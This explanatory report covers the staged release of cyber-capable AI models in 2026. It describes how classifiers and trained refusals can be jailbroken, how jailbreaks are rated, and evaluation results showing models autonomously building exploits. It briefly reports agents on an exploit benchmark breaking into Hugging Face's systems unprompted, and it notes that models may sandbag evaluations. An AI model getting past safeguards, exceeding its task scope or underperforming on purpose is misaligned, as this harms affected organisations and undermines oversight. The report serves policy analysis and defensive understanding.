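# Staged release of AI models with cyber capabilities, and whether their safeguards can resist universal jailbreaks

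## What are a staged release, a safeguard and a universal jailbreak?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released one new model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has strong safeguards that block help with cyberattacks. A small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

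In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, to different users or with different restrictions, instead of to everyone at once. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users, mostly security defenders, a less restricted version. Developers have turned to these approaches because some models can now find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 did both better than any other model of the time and better than all but the most skilled human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July and kept the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified defenders.

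Such an arrangement protects people only if the public version's safeguards hold against users who try to get round them.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Once the program's maintainers learn of the flaw, they can write a patch, a correction that users install. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists.

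The search for flaws is dual use, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. A company scanning its own code does the same technical work as a criminal scanning that code, until the company writes a patch and the criminal writes an exploit. As Anthropic points out in its account of Fable 5's safeguards, people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or from the patch itself. Computers whose owners have not yet installed the patch are then exposed. A lawful security test differs from a break-in in who does the work and with whose permission, and the wording of a request to an AI model seldom shows either.

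Security professionals have long held that searching for flaws is useful on balance, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. Writing an exploit is closer to an attack, so Anthropic aims to block automatic exploit generation in Fable 5 but allows some searching for flaws. OpenAI argues for wide access because, in its tests, GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. The company adds that this advantage for defenders may shrink as models improve.

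### Two precedents

Defenders were given head starts before AI models existed. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and proposes a publication date. The two sides negotiate, sometimes through a third party such as the coordination centre CERT/CC, and then publish together. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* recommends this procedure as the best balance of the competing interests. If the sides cannot agree on a date, the researcher may publish everything anyway. The purpose of coordination, according to CERT/CC, is "reducing adversary advantage" while someone fixes the flaw, because an announcement without a remedy can leave attackers better informed and users no safer.

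OpenAI applied similar thinking to AI models in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and cited earlier debates in cybersecurity and biotechnology about publishing dangerous findings. In May the company adopted the term "staged release" for its approach, which was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate the results of each stage.

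*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the larger versions under special agreements. Among other things, they looked at how readily people believed the text and how extremists might use the model.

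OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse over the nine months, but this is weak evidence for staged release. The company mostly watched public forums, where a capable state or criminal group would not have revealed its activity, and the result does not show whether the delay prevented harm or was never needed. Students at two universities also replicated GPT-2 on their own during the period, and one group published its model. Techzine, a trade publication, now calls the idea that GPT-2 was more than a toy laughable. Still, *Release Strategies* claimed that findings from the smaller models could inform decisions about the larger ones, and that claim does not depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was.

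A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer, Stability AI, initially offered only through a hosted service in 2022. Twelve days later, someone leaked the model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone can copy and run.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 as a series of successively larger models, each open to everyone. It published the weights, so it could not withdraw the models later. The stages of the 2026 releases differ instead in who may use the model and with what restrictions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model on servers that Anthropic controls, so Anthropic can change those restrictions or withdraw access. It withdrew access for all users three days after the launch, when the US government imposed export controls on both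 versions, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The model and the system around it

A model turns an input into an output. Users of Fable 5 interact with a deployed system, which is the model plus everything the developer puts around it. A safeguard is any measure in that system that keeps the model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as checks on who holds an account or monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse after it happens.

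The most important safeguard here is the classifier, a separate automated system that judges a request or an answer and can block it. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the substitution is supposed to be safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

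Because the layers are separate, a test result means little unless we know which layers were active. OpenAI's system card reports one set of attacks on GPT-5.6 without the full production safeguards, and OpenAI describes the result as a measure of one layer. An attacker who got past the model's trained refusals in that test might still have faced a classifier in the real product.

A classifier can err by missing a harmful request or by blocking a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Its recall is the share of harmful requests it catches. A developer can raise recall by making the classifier block more requests, but this also produces more false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, it made this band much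 wider than in any earlier launch.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to defeat it, and red-teamers of AI models spend much of their time looking for jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks matter much more than others, and Anthropic sorts them by how broadly they work.

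Cybersecurity requests range from the plainly harmless, such as routine debugging, to the plainly dangerous, such as building a chain of exploits. Searching for flaws falls in between because it could help either attackers or defenders. The classifier's cut-off is set well towards the harmless end of this range, with the safety margin just beyond it.

A minor jailbreak gets a request past the cut-off, but only into the safety margin or sometimes the ambiguous zone. The model then does something that the classifier's own rules should have blocked but that was unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches the dangerous end, but unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Anthropic rates the severity of most of these as low to moderate, because an attacker can do little else with them. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

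At the end of June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of its Fable 5 model as minor. It used its own scale and had a commercial interest in the result. Techzine's commentator agreed that the jailbreak that had prompted the export controls was minor, but admitted to knowing very little about the specifics.

Anthropic and OpenAI define "universal" slightly differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and so open up a wide range of cyber capabilities. OpenAI's system card describes jailbreaks that succeed across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. Anthropic's definition depends on the range of capabilities unlocked, and OpenAI's on whether the attacker can reuse the method. The two usually go together, but a trick that works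 unchanged on hundreds of requests of a single type would meet OpenAI's definition and might not meet Anthropic's. A broad approach that needs fresh work for every request would meet Anthropic's and might not meet OpenAI's. The clearest case is a single method that unlocks a whole class of prohibited requests without changes, which satisfies both definitions. Neither definition specifies how many requests are enough, so testers have had to decide that themselves.

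A jailbreak's breadth matters because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to get meaningful help. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and, the company argues, the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

Whether "exponentially" is right depends on what happens after a safeguard blocks a step. Suppose an attack has 50 steps, and each needs a separate jailbreak that works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If one block ends the attempt, for example because the developer closes the account, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, the attack takes an average of 50/0.9, or about 56, tries, and that number grows only in proportion to the length of the attack. The argument against narrow jailbreaks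 therefore depends on account enforcement as well as classifiers. A universal jailbreak weakens the argument in either case, because the same method works at every step.

A jailbreak's danger depends only partly on its breadth. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores breadth separately from capability gain, which is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. The company's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have helped an attacker greatly. The same output today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may therefore be much less dangerous than a narrow one that exposes a single unknown flaw in widely used software.

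### Whether one exists, and what it costs

People who argue about jailbreaks often confuse whether a system has any universal jailbreak with how hard it is to find and use one.

Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and three days later that someone would likely find one eventually. OpenAI thinks some likely exist for any model. These are judgements from experience, not proofs, but they come from the companies with the most to gain from claiming otherwise. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is consistent with these judgements, because a jailbreak can exist for months before anyone finds it.

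Both companies therefore aim to make universal jailbreaks difficult for attackers. OpenAI wants discovering one to take considerable time and effort. Anthropic wants any that remain to be slow and costly enough for it to detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It compares jailbreaks to flaws in ordinary software, which is never free of them, but concedes that software flaws are easier to find and patch.

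The effort needed to defeat a safeguard has two parts, finding a method and using it, and each can change separately. Finding a method may take an expert months, but it only has to be done once. If the method then appears online, the next attacker needs only the skill and the number of retries it takes to turn a known method into a working attack. The safeguard can therefore become much easier to defeat without any change to the safeguard itself. Anthropic's draft scale also scores the two parts separately, as discoverability and ease of weaponization.

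Making jailbreaks harder also deters only those attackers for whom the result isn't worth the effort. Anthropic expects determined attempts from people who could profit from cyberattacks, and its strategy against them depends on noticing a successful jailbreak quickly. The company therefore now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can search for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests.

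## What shows that a model is too capable to release to everyone at once?

Before a release, testers switch off a model's safeguards and measure how much it could help an attacker. With the safeguards on, testers could mistake a refusal for an inability, and they would learn little about what someone with a universal jailbreak could do. The results influence how strong the safeguards must be and who may use the model without them.

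OpenAI ties these decisions to written thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model might do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with some deliberate protection against attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, given in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

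- Without human intervention, the model can identify and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

These definitions leave room for judgement because they do not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

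OpenAI first treated a model as High, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 the same rating. To judge whether a model was High, the company had relied on two tests, one made up of professional-level hacking puzzles and the other of flaws in web applications. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 96.7% on the puzzles. OpenAI has since retired both tests because they no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

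OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had not finished testing, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

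OpenAI can release a model publicly at either rating. It released GPT-5.6, rated High, and Astra, rated Critical. Astra had stronger safeguards, and a small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity functions first. For Critical models, the framework also requires safeguards during development, because such a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and publicly cited the model's discoveries as evidence of its power. Anthropic said the model could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, and the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. That count doesn't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could use. Outsiders disagreed about Anthropic's claims, and governments wanted independent verification,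 according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, received early access. It has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Testers score finding flaws separately from completing attacks because the two take different skills. A model that searches code may find an input that crashes a program. To turn the crash into an exploit, it has to gain control of what the program reads and writes in memory, then use that control to run its own code. Browsers also confine web pages to a sandbox, a restricted compartment, so an attacker usually needs another flaw to get out.

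Two of the benchmarks OpenAI uses test finding a flaw and exploiting it separately. In SEC-bench Pro, the model receives an old version of a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs inside web pages, and has to find a flaw and write an input that triggers it. The set contains 183 confirmed flaws. In ExploitGym, the model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and earns credit only if it runs its own code on the target. The 869 challenges cover ordinary programs, a JavaScript engine and the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

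OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding flaws largely because of a third test, VulnLMP, in which the model worked on widely used, hardened software for days at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced crashes, explained their causes and sometimes gained limited control over a program's memory, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. Its main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more work and turning crashes into something an attacker could control. OpenAI treated the result as evidence that the model was High but below Critical.

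Less than two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra could build such exploits. The company had by then replaced VulnLMP with other tests, so its ratings of the two models are based partly on different evidence. Tests run on both models therefore give a better idea of how much changed.

### ExploitBench and the problem of memorised answers

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description and standard debugging tools, but no working example. Graders check for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, and combine the results of five attempts. A flaw scores 50% if the attempts together demonstrate 8 of the 16 capabilities, and 100% if any one attempt runs arbitrary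 code. The final score is the average across all the flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. One success in five attempts earns full marks, so Astra may not succeed every time. OpenAI also suspected that the score was inflated, because Astra could have encountered these older flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra received a flaw catalogued in 2023 and its patch, but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its own code.

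OpenAI therefore assembled a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process. It also discovered two zero-days and built them into an exploit. Astra is unlikely to have memorized these flaws, since even the maintainers did not know about them. OpenAI got these results with the less restricted version it offers to defenders, so they do not show what an ordinary user can get.

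Even when it uses new flaws, a benchmark of this kind tests only part of an attack. Someone has already found the flaw and told the model where to look, and nobody is watching the target for signs of intrusion. A JavaScript engine on its own also lacks some of the protections of a complete browser.

### Attacks on current software

The most direct evidence for the first Critical condition comes from tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of widely used products, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. This matters because in most AI-assisted research of this kind, a person points the model at promising code and keeps it out of dead ends.

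Astra developed a working attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

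These are complete exploits, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to produce. But OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to many critical systems, so the Critical rating involves some extrapolation.

Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber skills, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenges. Each challenge in its FrontierCyber benchmark gives the model a goal to reach on real software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prescribed method. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). One of the previously unknown flaws Astra found, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. On another benchmark, which requires a series of connected steps, Astra's average success rate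 was 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27%.

But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, for example, but only with the sandbox disabled. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite.

This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but the two are compatible. The Elite category contained only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7), so solving none does not rule out a modest ability. The difficulty labels are also predictions, and Astra solved a larger share of Hard challenges (39%) than of Medium ones (30%). The conditions differed too, since Irregular's test environments had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web.

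Evasion may be a more important limit, because an attacker in a network with competent defenders has to evade them as well as break in. Astra, the newer model, was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but practically no better at evasion. On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%.

### Simulated company networks

The second Critical condition concerns whole attacks, which tests on a single program cannot measure. AISI tests for these with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to work its way from one computer to the next. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to a complete takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

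| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
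| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of completed runs and also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs, though OpenAI later gave the result as 2 of 10. Such small differences mean little with so few runs, since a model that succeeds half the time will still complete three or fewer of ten runs about one time in six.

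AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI said it did not know whether the model could attack better defended networks, because it had not yet tested that. Its existing test, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* misreported this as a finding that the model cannot reliably attack hardened networks.

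Computing budgets also make the results uncertain. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving, so an attacker willing to pay for more might succeed at tasks the model failed in the test. For its shorter tasks, AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Failures are therefore weaker evidence than successes, and the possibility that models underperform on purpose weakens them further.

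AISI spent five months building Zero Energy to address some of these gaps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated malware protection. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it, and reviewers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not found a complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

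On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the range in every completed run. The models were given only the final objective, to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

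This result, from a body independent of OpenAI, comes close to the wording of the second Critical condition. But a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which let them skip the first break-in, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection was running, but there was no security team to investigate or respond.

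### From test results to real attacks

Some doubts about these tests concern the companies' marketing. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), a commentary from Airbus's security business, compared the excitement over Mythos Preview with earlier waves of enthusiasm for machine learning in security, which had usually ended in disappointment. Jowers was writing for a firm with its own services to sell, but his caution was reasonable in May, when the network results came from ranges without defences. Zero Energy has since made it harder to dismiss the progress as publicity.

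A more serious objection is that Zero Energy had no human defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A real attacker must also first get into the network and get past the public model's safeguards. AISI considers both important barriers, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

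Haigh cautions that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. He says that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

There is also one case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The incident shows that AI agents can compromise a real organisation without anyone directing them to, though a single case cannot show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

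Doubts about the best-defended organisations matter less to a release decision than they first appear to, because a model available to everyone could do serious damage even if it worked only against networks with ordinary weaknesses. The evidence for that is fairly strong. The case for restricting a particular model also weakens once other models catch up. Haigh expects models with freely downloadable weights to reach roughly Astra's level of cyber capability during 2027, because AISI reports that they are four to six months behind the leading models.

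## Who gets access first, and to which version of the model?

A developer can keep dangerous cyber capabilities from the public either by withholding the whole model or by releasing it with some functions blocked and unblocking them for vetted users. Anthropic took the first approach in April 2026 and switched to the second in June. OpenAI relied mainly on the second throughout the year.

Who gets access first, and to which version, determines how much a jailbreak matters. While a developer restricts a model to selected users, their head start does not depend on safeguards, because outsiders cannot jailbreak a model they cannot reach. Once the model is public, the selected users keep their advantage over attackers only as long as the safeguards hold.

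### A model for partners only

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

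Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards on a less capable model first.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

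In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, so the new members had at most a week with Mythos Preview before a stronger model was on sale to everyone. Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5, it gave up much of the precision and also blocked dual-use security work, which it left to Mythos 5.

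### One model at several levels of access

Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI verifies the identity of a person or organisation and then relaxes the safeguards for them. The programme began in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Quartz (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was extending it to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and helps analysts study malware without its source code.

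By May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences using a published flaw in web software. The default model refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not use the exploit on a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, also prepared the live test.

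OpenAI trained this first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. An improved version went to only about 30 partners in June, according to CyberMaterial, while OpenAI discussed the model and its future releases with the US government. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview that month and to the public in July.

In August OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also has fewer of those refusals.

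OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because the model itself declines most such requests, regardless of the outer layer. The test leaves out code review and incident response, which OpenAI recommends Blue for, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

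Daybreak Red also differs from Blue in capability, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days and build exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse at writing up flaws and on ExploitBench under standard conditions. OpenAI claims a clearer advantage for the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, released in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a report by the trade publication CyberScoop, says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

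If that is right, a perfect jailbreak would have different results under the two companies' designs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so such a jailbreak of Fable 5 would give someone roughly what a defender has with Mythos 5, whereas a jailbroken Astra would still lack the extra training that went into GPT-6 Cyber.

Astra's release in September had an additional stage. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of alpha testers and said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Google also restricted first access to a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, that autumn.

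| Release | Who is admitted | Vetting | What the developer lifts or adds | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Selection by Anthropic; security requirements for the June group | Access to a model with no public version | Safeguards strong enough for a public release |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, May | Individual defenders and organisations | Identity checks and secure login | Many classifier blocks on defensive work | Better verification and monitoring |
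| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and account controls | Refusals on authorised penetration testing | Feedback from partners, better verification |
| Mythos 5, June | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | Selection through Glasswing | The cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5 | A wider verification programme |
| Daybreak Blue, August | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity checks, legal declarations, security keys for individuals | The outer safeguards | A request for Red, for offensive testing |
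| Daybreak Red, August | Approved users doing advanced research or testing | As for Blue | Most trained refusals, with added cyber training | Release of a newer cyber model |
| Astra's advanced functions, September | A small group of alpha testers | Selection by OpenAI | Restrictions on advanced security work | Expansion through Daybreak Blue |

The conditions in the last column leave the timing to the developers. Anthropic did not define "strong enough" in its Glasswing announcements, and OpenAI planned in May to broaden access as verification and monitoring improved but did not say how much improvement it would require. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a stage ended because the developer met its condition or because a competitor was about to release something similar.

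### What applicants could get in December 2026

Newer models have replaced Mythos Preview. Everyone has been able to use Fable 5.2 since 9 November, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, its less restricted counterpart (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For security work, they apply to a programme that Anthropic reorganised in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the programme's three tiers.

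| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, with delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

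An individual applying for Defense Access must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation also needs evidence of its testing work, and must declare that it runs background checks and restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate permission.

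Some defenders use Mythos only indirectly. Since August, business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, have been able to run scans on a Mythos model and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only finished results cannot ask for an exploit. But a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own, as Anthropic intends.

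OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, selected Daybreak Red customers got the model first, and the other Daybreak Red customers were to get it over several weeks. OpenAI's designs in November are closer to Anthropic's than its April designs were, since both companies now have a public model with blocked functions and a less restricted one for approved users.

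### Did the first users fix what they found?

The case for giving defenders a head start is that they can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have one as good. The head start helps only if the patches reach users in time.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity within the first weeks. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the flaws the partners found remain confidential until users have had time to install patches, so outsiders cannot check the total.

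Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, the scans found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

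By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the roughly 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Across all severities, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects, and Anthropic knew of patches for only 97 (6%).

These are early figures. Many reports had only just gone out, and vendors customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, because some maintainers issue them without an announcement. But Anthropic acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work. Several maintainers said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

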